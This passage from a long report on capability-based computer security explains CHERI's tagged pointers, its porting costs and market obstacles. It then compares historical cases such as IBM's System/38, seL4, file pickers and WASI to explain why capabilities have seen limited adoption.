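- bounds, which mark the start and end of the memory that the pointer may reach;
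- permissions, such as reading, writing or running code;
- sealing information, which lets a program hold a pointer that it cannot use or change.

A program could forge these 128 bits by writing them directly, so the hardware keeps one more bit, the tag, for each block of memory that could hold a capability. Programs cannot write the tag as data. If a program overwrites any part of a capability with ordinary bytes, the hardware clears the tag, and the processor blocks any read, write or jump through a capability whose tag is clear.

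When the processor starts, it creates a few capabilities that cover all of memory, and software derives all the others from these. The instructions for deriving a capability can narrow its bounds or remove permissions, which is called attenuation. The processor enforces attenuation on every pointer, clearing the tag if software tries to widen the bounds.

KeyKOS and Zircon keep capabilities in tables that only the kernel can change. A CHERI program keeps them in its own memory, mixed with its other data, and the tag makes this safe. The processor checks the bounds while it calculates the address, without looking anything up. The designers compressed the bounds because storing two more full addresses would have made pointers four times their normal size. As a result, software sometimes has to add padding around an object.

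### One buffer overflow

The C function below copies a name from a network packet. Its programmer forgot to check that the name fits.

```c
void read_name(const char *packet, int length) {
    char name[16];
    for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
        name[i] = packet[i];
    /* uses name */
}
```

Suppose `name` occupies addresses 1000 to 1015, and an attacker sends 40 bytes. On an ordinary processor, the loop writes the last 24 bytes over whatever comes next in memory. That may include the return address, which determines where the processor continues when the function ends. An attacker who chooses those bytes well can make the processor continue somewhere else. (Many systems add defences against this particular trick, and attackers have repeatedly found ways past them.)

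On a CHERI processor, the same code runs like this:

1. The compiler creates a capability for `name` with bounds from 1000 to 1015.
2. The first 16 writes succeed.
3. The seventeenth write is to address 1016. The processor finds that this is out of bounds and raises an exception before anything in memory changes.
4. The operating system sends the program a signal, which normally ends it.

An attacker might find a different bug that does allow overwriting the return address. The return address is also a capability, so the attacker's bytes clear its tag and the jump fails. Guessing the right 128 bits would not help, because the tag is not one of them.

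CHERI does not catch every overflow. If `name` were a field in a larger structure, the bounds on a pointer to it could cover the whole structure, so an overflow could still reach the neighbouring fields. Compilers can set tighter bounds, but this breaks the common C technique of finding a structure from a pointer to one of its fields.

### Recompiling and redesigning

Programmers can get memory safety from CHERI mostly by recompiling their software, but compartmentalisation takes much more work because they have to redesign it. Watson and colleagues describe memory safety as protection against an "imperfect programmer" and compartmentalisation as protection against a "malicious programmer".

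Memory safety alone would not have prevented the accident at Tymshare, which could have happened even if all the compiler's pointers were valid. A CHERI pointer controls access to memory, but access to files still depends on the operating system's ordinary rules unless someone redesigns the software.

With compartmentalisation, a programmer could confine an image-decoding library to the image it reads and the buffer it writes to. An attacker who took over the library could not reach the rest of the program's memory. But the programmer has to decide where to divide the program, what each part needs, and what to do when one part fails. The same decisions made gzip much harder to convert to Capsicum than tcpdump.

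Compartmentalisation is also further from practical use than memory safety, according to *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a report for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) describes a meeting of CHERI users who did not share a definition of compartmentalisation and had trouble understanding the documentation. Some developers had expected a compiler option or something like a container, but had to use low-level features instead.

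The easier part of CHERI makes the memory inside a program safer but leaves the program's ambient authority unchanged, so it gives programmers much less than KeyKOS or E promised.

### How many lines had to change

The best evidence about porting comes from Cambridge's own projects. In 2021, researchers adapted about 6 million lines of desktop software in three staff-months, changing about 1,600 lines (0.026%). The FreeBSD kernel needed changes to 1.4% of its lines, more than fifty times the rate, because a kernel has to manage capabilities for other programs as well as use them.

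Watson and colleagues found that most modern C and C++ code needed little or no change. Older code caused more trouble because it often stored pointers in ordinary integers, which cannot hold a CHERI pointer's bounds or tag. A sorting function can also break a program if it copies structures containing pointers as plain data.

By version 23.11, CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, had about 10,000 memory-safe software packages, compared with about 24,000 ordinary ones for the same machine. Some of the memory-safe packages passed extensive tests, while others were known only to compile. Several important programs had no memory-safe version, including the main Java runtime, Chrome's JavaScript engine, the MySQL database, Firefox and Chromium. Users could run ordinary versions of these on the same machine, but without CHERI's memory protection.

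Arm built Morello, a prototype processor, by adding CHERI to one of its server designs. The smallest measured slowdown was 5.7%, on part of a standard set of processor benchmarks. The researchers got this figure by running a retuned version of the design on reprogrammable hardware and working around a flaw in the design, so the actual Morello chip would have been slower. They estimated that a mature processor, which nobody has built, would be 1.82% to 2.98% slower with CHERI. Some improvement is plausible, because Arm had only a year for prototyping.

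CHERI's security benefit is sometimes overstated. Microsoft's security team estimated that CHERI, with all its memory protections switched on, would reliably stop over two-thirds of memory-safety vulnerabilities. People often claim that these make up about 70% of all software vulnerabilities. If both figures are right, CHERI would stop roughly half of all vulnerabilities. But in 2025 the funding agency UKRI announced, in *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*, that CHERI "blocks up to 70% of the most common cyberattacks". Stopping half of all vulnerabilities would still be a great improvement for a processor slowdown of a few percent.

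### Fifteen defence teams

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) gave outside teams up to 12 months to port software to Morello boards. It received 29 proposals, and 15 teams from companies and universities took part. They chose their own software, including drone libraries, a smart camera, a web stack and a Python interpreter. Only one team had extensive CHERI experience. Faily, who works at Dstl, analysed the teams' final reports and found six kinds of obstacle.

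| Obstacle | An example from the teams' work |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | A Python package would not install because nobody had ported the libraries it needed |
| Scarce knowledge | Guides were out of date, scattered across sites, or assumed expert readers |
| Missing tools | Teams could not use their normal programming environments or code analysers |
| Performance | A popular communication framework sometimes lost 35% of its throughput |
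| Unstable platform | Boards reset themselves, and some drivers crashed the operating system |
| Technical debt | A build tool used pointer size to detect the type of machine, and 128-bit pointers confused it |

Few of these obstacles come from capabilities themselves. Morello was an experimental board, and CheriBSD was unfamiliar to teams used to Linux. One team had to make its application's logic independent of the operating system and get that version working on Linux before moving it to CheriBSD. Faily could not tell how much of the slowdown came from CHERI, Morello's design or errors in the ports. But the 128-bit pointers and new exceptions would create work on any CHERI machine.

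The teams also confirmed that porting can be easy. One compiled a library of 216,650 lines after adding ten lines of build configuration and changing 39 others, about 0.02% of the total. Faily points out that such counts leave out the time programmers spend finding which lines to change. Teams found that CHERI's tools detected memory errors better than the tools they normally used. One team thought it worth testing software on Morello even if the finished product would run on an ordinary chip.

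The study is limited because Faily coded the reports alone, commercial restrictions prevented direct quotation, and Dstl collected no common measure of effort. The teams also did little security testing beyond a few attempts to write outside an object's bounds. Still, they were more like ordinary customers than CHERI's designers were, and their experience supports Cambridge's claim about lines of code more than any claim that moving to CHERI is quick.

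Defence buyers also worry that a program that stops when it detects an error may be dangerous if it controls a vehicle or aircraft. Another concern is getting safety-critical software certified, because much of the open-source software that CHERI depends on lacks the records of requirements and testing that certifiers expect.

### What happens after a program frees memory

When a program frees an object's memory, the system can give that memory to another object. If the program still has a pointer to the old object, it can use that pointer to read or change the new one. Bounds don't prevent this, because the old pointer's bounds still match the memory. Protection against such errors is called temporal safety.

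Faily writes that CHERI "does not provide temporal safety" and that there were no plans to add it. This is true of the pointer format alone, but it is misleading about CHERI systems. Watson and colleagues had reported in 2024 that CheriBSD 23.11 included temporal safety for ordinary programs, though not for its kernel. It works in three steps:

1. When a program frees an object, the system puts the memory in quarantine instead of reusing it.
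2. From time to time, the system searches memory for capabilities that point into the quarantine and clears their tags.
3. It then releases the quarantined memory for reuse, since no working pointer to the old objects remains.

A CHERI system can find every pointer to freed memory because a tag distinguishes capabilities from other data. KeyKOS could check a factory for holes, meaning capabilities that could leak data, for much the same reason. CHERI's approach takes extra processor work and leaves some memory unused in quarantine.

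CHERIoT, a version of CHERI that Microsoft developed for small embedded devices, makes it easier to stop programs from using freed memory, because its chips have so little memory that the system can search all of it often. *CHERIoT* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2023) promises reliable protection against such use. A second paper, also called *CHERIoT*, reports that the design keeps source code compatible. For small devices at least, this weakens Faily's later suggestion that adding the protection to CHERI would probably break compatibility.

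Temporal safety is still incomplete for the short-lived objects that functions keep on the stack, because programs create and discard them too quickly for quarantine. C++ programs in particular sometimes use such objects after discarding them. The CHERI Research Centre, which the UK government helped Cambridge set up in 2025, still lists temporal safety among its research topics.

### Chip makers, software makers and buyers

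The UK government paid for Morello through Digital Security by Design, a programme it announced in 2019, because it did not expect companies to develop CHERI chips on their own. DSIT describes a deadlock in which chip makers won't produce a processor without software to run on it, software makers won't write for a processor that doesn't exist, and buyers don't ask for either, largely because they are unaware of the risks. DSIT's researchers called the remaining barriers "largely economic" and doubted that any customer valued the extra security enough to pay for a new commercial processor and its software.

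They looked at five markets.

| Market | What favours CHERI | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded and connected devices | Simple, cheap processors, and often little old code | Low profit margins on consumer devices |
| Telecoms equipment | Fewer security repairs over a long working life | Expensive equipment that operators replace slowly |
| Defence | Government can ask for it when buying equipment | Small orders and secrecy about results |
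| Cars | Attacks can endanger people | Long development cycles, complex supply chains and regulation |
| Phones and tablets | The largest market for powerful processors | See below |

DSIT judged that phone makers were unlikely to adopt CHERI soon. Phone processors are expensive to design, and CHERI would take up chip space that could be used for features buyers notice. Google or Apple would also have to recompile and check an entire operating system and support a huge number of apps. DSIT's researchers estimated this would take "many thousands, if not millions" of engineering hours. Without an order from a phone maker, Arm had no commercial reason to develop Morello into a finished product.

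Cambridge found that 0.026% of lines needed changes, but a phone maker still has to test all of its code to find the few lines that fail. It also depends on app developers, who have their own priorities. Fuchsia faced a similar problem with other companies' apps.

Lack of awareness can't be the main reason in the phone market, since Arm, Google, Apple and Microsoft all knew about CHERI. It may matter more elsewhere. DSIT counted 136 companies and about 875 people with some involvement in CHERI, mostly in the UK, and found that engineers and security staff knew much more about it than senior managers did. The government programme had lent out nearly 40 Morello boards, which cost around $10,000 each, mostly to small companies. The support offered was too small to interest the large firms whose orders could have broken the deadlock.

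Companies that design both chips and the devices that use them could avoid part of the problem, because one management controls both decisions. DSIT names Samsung as the most important example in South Korea, but warns that divisions within such a company can also fail to coordinate.

### The wait for chips

In mid-2024, Watson and colleagues expected the first commercial CHERI products within 18 months, and expected SCI Semiconductor, which employs one of CHERI's designers, to ship chips for embedded devices from late 2024. In November 2025, the CHERIoT project (2025) reported that SCI's first chips, ICENI, were on their way back from the factory, with mass production planned for 2026. The project announced the first CHERIoT silicon on 4 March 2026. A month later, *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026) still described ICENI as a prototype. SCI was by then more than a year behind the 2024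 forecast.

Codasip, a European processor company, has sold processor designs with CHERI since late 2023, and DSIT credits it with the first commercial version. Codasip developed them without money from the UK programme because it wanted to be first in the market. But its customers buy only a design, which they must build into their own chips before anyone can use a CHERI device.

The most recent broad survey, the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026), found that use was growing but concentrated in "evaluation, prototype, and early pilot stages". The Alliance promotes CHERI, so it has no reason to understate adoption. Software was improving quickly, and hardware more slowly. The Alliance listed the main barriers as limited production silicon, fragmented tools, skills shortages, gaps in certification, unfinished standards and limited commercial demand.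 Its list of promising sectors included embedded systems, telecoms and defence, but not phones.

Finney, who runs the Alliance's adoption programme, listed the shortage of chips first among the interim findings, and specifically mentioned chips that can run Linux. ICENI is a microcontroller for small devices, so it does not fill that gap. A company that wants to run a CHERI server still has few alternatives to Morello, a research prototype that Arm made in limited numbers and that Cambridge uses to host the CHERI Research Centre's website.

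The standards are also unfinished. RISC-V is an open processor design that many companies can implement, and a common CHERI extension would let software compiled for one company's chips run on another's. The draft standard was at version 0.9.3 in January 2026, according to the CHERI Alliance's *Towards a reference QEMU for CHERI platform emulation* (2026). The Research Centre's 2026 news page lists the work as in progress. The European standards body ETSI is separately defining memory safety so that buyers can specify it in contracts.

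Public money has paid for much of this progress and now also goes towards finding customers. In a 2025 notice on Find a Tender, the government cited "underinvestment" by private companies in memory safety and offered about £800,000 to remove obstacles to adoption. In November 2025, UKRI announced up to £21 million more. The chip company EnSilica won a government contract to develop an off-the-shelf CHERI processor, according to SecurityBrief UK. The consultancy PA is running another programme, which will combine demand from several priority sectors, according to Ravishankar's *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (2026).

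Officials still want proof that CHERI benefits customers. At a conference in spring 2026, Finn (2026, *DSIT at CHERI Blossoms 2026*) asked CHERI's supporters for "clear evidence-based adoption stories". At the same event, Whitehouse (2026, *CHERI*), the National Cyber Security Centre's technology chief, wanted the community to measure the returns and reduce the cost of adoption.

On the adoption scale, Morello is a research prototype. Codasip's designs count as a shipped product only on a generous reading, since few people can buy a device that contains one. No platform is known to enable CHERI by default. In slides dated 7 October 2026, the CHERI Alliance (2026) still marks parts of the chain from research to users as "to be done".

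Software has therefore progressed more than the other two parts of the deadlock. Thousands of packages compile for CHERI, and the Alliance found software advancing faster than hardware. If missing software had been the only obstacle, chip makers should have responded more strongly by now. Weak demand better explains the lack of a large processor, although the engineering of a first chip explains some of ICENI's delay.

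### Rust, software checks, memory tags and translation

Buyers who want memory safety can get much of it on chips available today, without waiting for CHERI.

**Rust** is a programming language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. DSIT's researchers thought that Rust made sense for entirely new products, but they expected rewriting existing software to take more effort than adapting it to CHERI. Watson and colleagues estimate that there are over 12 billion lines of open-source C and C++ alone, far too much to rewrite soon. Programmers can also switch off some of Rust's checks in blocks marked "unsafe", where an error can bring back the old vulnerabilities. Watson and colleagues suggest using Rust and CHERI together, since CHERI can protect a Rust program against mistakes in its unsafe blocks and in the C libraries it uses.

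**Software bounds checks** do in code what CHERI does in the processor. The compiler or a library adds a comparison before each array access, and the program stops if the index is out of range. A company can switch them on one component at a time. But a plain C pointer doesn't record how large its object is, so programmers often have to supply that information or use different types. The checks also slow programs down, protect only the code that has them, and don't detect the use of freed memory. They may be good enough for a company that mainly fears overflows in its own C++ code.

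Memory tagging is available in recent Arm processors. Each piece of memory and each pointer carries a small numeric label, and the hardware reports when the two don't match. Arm's version has sixteen possible labels, so a wrong pointer with a random label would get through about one time in sixteen. DSIT says that memory tagging costs less to adopt than CHERI. CHERI's designers object that an attacker may guess or discover the label, whereas guessing cannot produce a valid CHERI tag. Memory tagging gives weaker protection, but phone makers can adopt it without redesigning their software around 128-bit pointers.

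If tools could translate C into a safer language with little human work, they could undermine the strongest argument for CHERI, which is that it avoids rewriting old code. The translation must still preserve what the program does, including undocumented behaviour, and C programs often use pointers in ways that have no direct equivalent in Rust. Someone then has to test the result and, in defence or aviation, certify it again. Better tools could also make porting to CHERI easier, but porting already takes less work than rewriting, so CHERI has less to gain from them than Rust does.

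Ravishankar objects to most of these alternatives, arguing that patches, rewrites and safer languages "do not scale" to the amount of old code in use. This argument is reasonable for telecoms equipment or military systems, where software stays in service for decades, but weaker for the market that DSIT expected to adopt CHERI first. DSIT thought the ideal customer was a maker of embedded devices who could start with no old code, but that customer could also write the product in Rust and run it on an ordinary chip.

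CHERIoT's supporters argue that even new devices usually include C code from suppliers, and that compartments can contain that code if it fails. Several of Dstl's teams also wanted CHERI on devices too small for today's hypervisors and memory-safe languages. But this argument depends largely on compartmentalisation, the part of CHERI that needs more redesign and that Dstl's teams found hardest to learn. Customers with the most old code have a stronger reason to buy CHERI for memory safety alone, but they also tend to be the slowest to replace their hardware.

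## Where have capabilities been widely adopted?

IBM was delivering a business computer with tagged, unforgeable pointers in 1980, while CHERI's customers are still waiting for chips. Capabilities, or parts of the idea, have also spread to small kernels in phones and vehicles, file-selection dialogs, and WebAssembly's system interface. Any explanation of why KeyKOS and Capsicum saw limited adoption has to be consistent with these cases.

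### IBM's System/38 and AS/400

IBM announced the System/38, a capability computer for transaction processing and databases, in 1978. *The IBM System/38*, a chapter in Henry Levy's 1984 book on such computers, notes that customers could at first program it only in two business languages, COBOL and RPG III. IBM sold about 20,000 in five years, according to trade-press estimates. The AS/400 succeeded the System/38 in 1988 and sold much better. IBM still develops the AS/400's operating system, now called IBM i.

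A System/38 program reached every object through a 16-byte pointer. Each 32-bit word of memory had a hidden tag bit, and the hardware accepted a pointer only if all four of its tag bits were set. If a program changed any part of a pointer with an ordinary instruction, the machine cleared the tag. CHERI protects its 128-bit pointers in much the same way.

IBM offered two kinds of pointer to system objects such as programs, queues and database records:

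- An "authorized" pointer carried access rights. A program could use it without any further check, store it, or pass it to another process. This was a capability in the full sense.
- An "unauthorized" pointer identified the object but carried no rights. On each use the machine checked whether everyone could use the object, and if not, it looked in the profile of the user running the program.

IBM kept both authorized and unauthorized pointers because nobody could revoke an authorized pointer, which stayed valid for as long as the object existed. An owner could cancel access through unauthorized pointers by changing a user's profile, but these pointers were slower and worked badly for sharing. Levy's chapter gives the example of a tree of memory segments, where passing someone an unauthorized pointer to the tree was useless until the owner had also given that person's profile access to each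 segment.

IBM later kept the pointers but stopped ordinary programs from storing access rights in them. Accounts of the change usually date it to an early AS/400 release, V1R3, and say that IBM had come to see irrevocable pointers as a security risk. According to IBM's current manual page, *Resolve System Pointer (RSLVSP)*, a program can request rights for a pointer, but the machine ignores the request if the program runs in "user state", as customers' programs normally do. MC Press Online's *A Close Study of i5/OS Machine Interface (MI) Pointers* shows that the pointers still have bits for nine kinds of authority, which only IBM's system-level code can set.

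The machine's security levels, which administrators choose, limit which objects a program can reach directly, but the rule against putting rights in pointers applies at every level. According to IBM's *Security level 40*, a program at level 30 that uses an unsupported interface to reach an object leaves an entry in the audit log, while at levels 40 and 50 the attempt fails. In a 1999 mailing-list post, *MATCTX (was Detecting changing objects...)*, bvining, apparently an IBM employee, recalls the decision behind this. Around release V2R3, IBM stopped user programs at level 40 and above from following pointers to the system's own objects. That broke some instructions for those programs, so IBM supplied a wrapper for at least one, the instruction that lists a directory's contents.

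Without authorized pointers, the AS/400's access control is a form of ambient authority. A program can look up an object by name and use it if the user's profile allows. The System/38 also had a feature called profile adoption, which let a program's owner give it the owner's authority in addition to the caller's. Hardy's compiler at Tymshare had the same combination of authorities, so a careless program that adopted its owner's profile could also become a confused deputy.

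Silent Signal's *Below MI* (2024), a security company's study of IBM i 7.4, found that overwriting a pointer still clears its tag and that the program stops when it tries to use the damaged pointer. But the pointers have no bounds for individual objects, so a C program in the study read and wrote past the end of an array without an error. Below level 50, all programs share one address space and are separated mainly by checks that IBM's translator inserts when it turns a program into machine code. The researchers used administrator tools to remove one such check from a test program, which could then read and write other users' memory.

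IBM paid for the design, and most customers probably never knew about the pointers. Their compilers produced an intermediate language that the machine translated into its own instructions, so COBOL programmers did not have to handle capabilities. Security was only part of IBM's reason for this design. IBM (1978) listed programs' independence from hardware details as its first design goal and "integrity and authorization capability" as its second, using "capability" in its everyday sense.

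Customers found it hard to move their old software from IBM's System/34 to the System/38, and IBM soon released the System/36 for them. The later move from the System/38 to the AS/400 was easier because the new machine could translate the stored intermediate code again, and IBM (1988) promised "easy migration for most applications". Tightening security caused more trouble. IBM's *Security Level 40 Testing* advises administrators to turn on auditing and look for failures before they raise the level, and Silent Signal thinks few sites use level 50 because it breaks other companies' software. Even the ordinary permissions were underused. Jeff Uehling, IBM i's security architect, told IT Jungle that there was "a huge gap between how secure the system could be and reality", and IBM added a tool that records which authority each application needs.

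### L4 in phones and seL4 in aircraft

L4, a small kernel that passed messages faster than EROS, originally had no capabilities. The German computer scientist Jochen Liedtke designed it in the 1990s for fast message passing. According to a 1999 comparison by Shapiro and colleagues, L4 addressed messages by thread ID, while EROS used capabilities. An L4 program could pass on access to memory pages, but not rights to other objects.

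From the mid-2000s, many mobile phones ran versions of L4 on their modem chips. Open Kernel Labs, an Australian company that sold one version, counted more than a billion devices. Phone and chip makers wanted a small, fast kernel that could protect parts of their software from each other. One Motorola phone also used it to run Linux and the modem software on the same processor, which saved the cost of a second one. Open Kernel Labs added capabilities to its kernel only in a later version, so not all of those devices count as capability systems, and the company's total does not show how many do.

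seL4 is a full capability system. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian government-funded institute, designed it in the L4 family but drew on KeyKOS and EROS for its access control. A program can ask the kernel for a service only through a capability, which the kernel keeps in a protected table. Memory works the same way. After start-up the kernel allocates none for itself, and a program that wants a new process or message channel must hold a capability to unused memory and turn part of that memory into the new object. The kernel also records which capabilities came from which, so a program can revoke every copy it has handed out. The System/38's authorized pointers lacked exactly this.

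In 2009 the seL4 team completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code, fewer than 10,000 lines, does what its specification requires. Later proofs showed that the kernel isolates programs that hold no capabilities connecting them. Customers who choose seL4 for its proofs are therefore also adopting capabilities, because the isolation proofs depend on them.

DARPA, which also funded CHERI, paid for the best-known trial, in which Boeing and its partners moved the mission computer of an unmanned helicopter to seL4 in stages. They first ran the existing Linux software in a virtual machine on top of the kernel, then moved the important parts one at a time into separate components. During a test, attackers who already controlled a Linux virtual machine could not break out of it to interfere with the flight. The engineers had to rewrite or repackage the parts they moved. The rest kept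 running on Linux and still had its usual weaknesses, but these were confined to its own compartment.

The same programme tried seL4 in military trucks, and the Chinese car maker NIO has said that it uses the kernel in the operating system for its electric cars. These uses have shipped, but on a far smaller scale than L4 in phones. As in KeyKOS's hosted UNIX and Fuchsia's Linux containers, capabilities isolate the old software from the rest of the system but do not separate its internal parts.

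### File pickers

Phones, browsers and Macs have adopted something like CapDesk's way of granting access, in which a user gives a program access to a file by choosing it in an "Open" dialog.

On a Mac, an app in Apple's sandbox cannot read most of the user's documents. When the app calls the usual function to show an Open dialog, the system draws the dialog in a separate process that can access all the user's files. Once the user picks a file, the system extends the app's sandbox to include it. Apple built this into the existing function, so many apps needed no new code to open a document. Apple has required sandboxing for Mac App Store apps since 2012, but developers can still distribute unsandboxed apps elsewhere, which is how most old software kept running.

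Android required more work from developers, because since 2013 its file picker has returned a reference that an app must open through a special interface instead of by path name. Developers whose apps could already read all of shared storage had little reason to switch until Google began restricting that access around 2019.

Capabilities were easiest to adopt in web browsers, because web pages had never been able to open files by name, so web programmers had no old habits to give up. In *Why isn't capability-based security more common?*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, killerstorm gives browsers as an example of a design that treats programs as untrusted from the beginning.

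Programs sometimes need access to more than the one chosen file. Another participant in that discussion mentions SQLite, a widely used database library, which creates a journal file next to the database it is changing. A program with access only to the database cannot create the journal. Apple lets developers declare such companion files in advance, and lets apps save a grant of access so that a list of recent documents still works after a restart. Each exception adds work for the developer and widens the app's access a little.

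Apple's and Google's pickers borrow only one part of the capability model, which is that choosing an item also grants permission to use it. Access depends on the system's record of which app received the grant, not on holding the path or reference, so another app that copies it gains no access. Within the app, any library can then use the file. Both companies also let users grant an app all their photos or contacts through a prompt, which gives the app ambient authority over them. File pickers have still probably introduced a capability idea to more people than all the systems in the earlier sections combined, without requiring them to learn anything.

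### WebAssembly's system interface

WebAssembly is a compact format for programs that started in browsers. Developers usually produce it by compiling C, C++ or Rust. A module cannot make system calls. The only outside functions it can call are those that its host, the program running it, supplies when loading it. In object-capability terms, the host decides the module's endowment.

Outside a browser, modules needed a common way to read files and check the time. Mozilla and others announced the WebAssembly System Interface, WASI, in 2019. Its designers deliberately chose capabilities, and they took much of the first version from CloudABI, a cut-down Unix interface that had grown out of Capsicum. Opening a file works like this:

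1. The person running the module names the directories it may use, for example with `wasmtime --dir=data count.wasm`. Wasmtime is one of the programs that can act as host.
2. The host opens `data` and gives the module a descriptor for it.
3. When the C code calls `fopen("data/words.txt")`, the module's C library finds that the path begins with a directory it holds. It passes the host that directory's descriptor and the rest of the path.
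4. The host checks that the path stays inside the directory and opens the file.

Without the `--dir` option, the call fails because the module has no directory to start from. The programmer writes the same `fopen()` as before, and the C library translates it. Capsicum does not translate these calls for programs in capability mode, so its programmers have to find and move them themselves.

Developers must still recompile their programs, because existing program files do not run. The interface lacks `fork()`, which Unix programs use to start other processes, and the first version had little support for networking, so some software needed larger changes or could not be ported at all. The grants can also be coarse. For example, a user who passes the root directory gives the module access to nearly everything.

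The companies that pay for WASI mostly want to run other people's code on their own servers. Shopify, for example, lets outside developers write discount rules for online shops as WebAssembly modules. In the original design, a module reads the shopping cart from standard input and writes its result to standard output, with no access to files. These developers don't need to know that they are using a capability system, and neither do those who write MetaMask's plug-ins in Hardened JavaScript. WASI reaches the last step of the adoption scale because outside programmers write for it, though it is still used far less than ordinary server software.

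### Full systems and borrowed parts

| Case | How much of the capability model | Did the adopter want capabilities? | Who changed code | Old software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System/38 | Full for authorized pointers, beside ordinary access lists | As a way to address objects efficiently | IBM | System/34 programs hard to move |
| AS/400 and IBM i | Unforgeable pointers, with rights checked by user | Inherited them | IBM, and vendors affected by higher security levels | Mostly ran after retranslation |
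| L4 in phones | Little or none in early versions | No, wanted a small, fast kernel | Phone and chip makers | Linux could run on top |
| seL4 | Full | Partly, wanted proven isolation | Builders of each system | Ran in a virtual machine |
| File pickers | Choosing a file also grants it | Wanted to limit apps without more prompts | Platform owners, and some app developers | Often ran unsandboxed |
| WASI | Full for files, at the module's edge | Yes | Compiler and library authors, then developers who recompiled | Needed recompiling |

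Where capabilities have been widely adopted, someone other than the application programmer has usually done most of the capability work. IBM built it into its compilers and the machine's translator, Apple built it into a dialog box, and WASI handles it in a C library, so programmers could keep writing COBOL or calling `fopen()`. seL4 is the exception because engineers have to divide each system into components themselves. It has spread mainly where a failure could crash a vehicle and a government or manufacturer would pay for that labour.

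Adopters also usually had a reason other than security to buy these systems. System/38 customers wanted a business computer with a database, and phone makers wanted to use one fewer processor. Where security was the main reason, as with file pickers and WASI, the platform's owner allowed third-party programs onto its devices or servers and could reject those that broke the rules.

Among the cases that clearly involve capabilities, the AS/400 and the file pickers reached the most people. Both compromise by checking who is asking when they decide access, which a pure capability system avoids. IBM's customers needed to be able to withdraw access, and IBM used profiles for this. Forwarding objects like Redell's would have made capabilities revocable, but profiles already existed and administrators understood them.

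## Which explanations fit all the cases?

Besides the problems of POSIX compatibility, retrofit cost, unfamiliarity and weak market incentives, capabilities may also have been too slow, and buyers may already have had a good enough substitute. People who built capability systems, and people who decided against them, have also published explanations, some of which point to other causes.

### What the builders of CAL blamed

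Lampson and Sturgis built CAL, a capability operating system for the Control Data 6400 computer, with colleagues at Berkeley between 1968 and 1971. According to their 1976 paper, *Reflections on an Operating System Design*, the money ran out because, after three years, CAL was neither efficient nor usable enough for the university's computer centre to offer it to users. An early estimate had suggested that the machine could serve 200 people doing simple interactive work, but CAL could serve only about 15.

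Lampson and Sturgis gave three reasons for CAL's problems. The system contained too many untested ideas, and the team had no time to rebuild the parts that didn't work. The managers were inexperienced and put effort into whatever looked interesting. The team also mistook a kernel for an operating system, and so "drastically underestimated" the work of making CAL usable by ordinary programmers. None of these reasons concerns capabilities, which Lampson and Sturgis called "very successful" apart from one problem with the disk.

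That problem may have mattered more than they allowed. CAL's kernel kept its objects in fast memory and left the disk to a separate layer of software. That layer could copy a list of capabilities to disk as ordinary data, but restoring the list would have meant turning data into capabilities. The kernel could not allow that without letting the layer forge any capability. The lists therefore stayed in fast memory, as did most other kinds of object, and took up more room than the designers expected. A shortage of this memory limited CAL to 15 users, so the capability design probably contributed to the limit. KeyKOS avoided the problem because its kernel wrote everything to disk itself.

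Eight years later, *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, the closing chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 book, listed the drawbacks of capability computers. They used extra storage, had to search for objects that no program could reach any more, and made calls between protected programs slow. Levy still thought there was probably "no inherent reason" for them to be slower than other machines. He expected their success to depend on whether object-based programming succeeded. Object-based programming did succeed, in languages such as C++ and Java, but those languages ran on ordinary processors.

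### Can a central policy control capabilities?

Military and government buyers want rules that no individual program can override. A common pair of rules lets a program read only files at or below its own level of secrecy, and write only to files at or above it, so that secrets cannot flow downwards. In 1984 Earl Boebert argued that a pure capability machine could not enforce this. His attack, as Miller and colleagues retell it, has three steps:

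1. A low-level program holds a capability to write to a low-level file. It stores that capability in the file itself.
2. A high-level program, which may read low-level files, reads the capability out.
3. The high-level program can now read a secret and write it into the low-level file.

Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. KeyKOS, EROS and E treat sending data and sending capabilities as separate operations, so a designer can let the high-level program read data from below but not capabilities. They concede that Boebert is right about systems in which a capability is a string of bits, like a password. Their reply is convincing, and they cite a formal proof that separate controls on data and capabilities are enough.

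Their answer on revocation is correct but less complete. It relies on forwarders, which the owner has to set up before granting access. An administrator can therefore withdraw access that a colleague granted earlier only if the colleague set up a forwarder. With user profiles on IBM's System/38, administrators could withdraw access without this preparation, except for access held through authorized pointers.

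*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, explains why researchers thought they had proven such things impossible. The proofs covered only which program held which reference and left out what the programs in between might do, such as refusing to forward a message.

In a 2015 mailing-list post, the security researcher Peter Gutmann compared the 2003 paper "Capability Myths Demolished" to an imaginary "Monorail Myths Demolished". He argued that anyone can demolish myths by choosing examples carefully and proposing solutions that need not work in practice. His objection doesn't affect the paper's answer to Boebert, who had claimed that something was impossible, since one working design refutes such a claim. The objection is fairer when applied to adoption, because a mechanism can be sound and still be too much trouble to use.

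A harder objection came from the designers of Flask, an architecture that lets an organisation change its security policy without rebuilding the system. In the *Capability-Based Systems* part of the Flask paper, Smalley (1999) points out that whoever holds a capability decides whether to pass it on, whereas a central policy has to control how access spreads. Hydra, a capability system from the 1970s, and KeyKOS had added ways to limit this spread. On Smalley's account, these additions generally supported only the policies their designers intended, and made the systems complex enough to lose much of their appeal.

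The 2003 paper does not discuss Flask, and its reply to Boebert is incomplete because it relies on arranging everyone's references in advance to suit one policy. If the policy changes after programs have exchanged references, someone has to find and revoke the ones that the new policy forbids. Smalley proposes checking capabilities against a central policy, as the Flask prototype did, and keeping them to limit each program's authority, a use he calls "potentially valuable". His argument therefore supports a hybrid system, much like the one IBM reached with the AS/400.

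The policy objection explains limited adoption only among governments and large companies whose administrators expect to control access centrally. It doesn't explain the limited adoption of Capsicum, which left FreeBSD's ordinary permissions in place, or of CHERI's memory protection, which doesn't affect who may open a file.

### Builders look back in 2025

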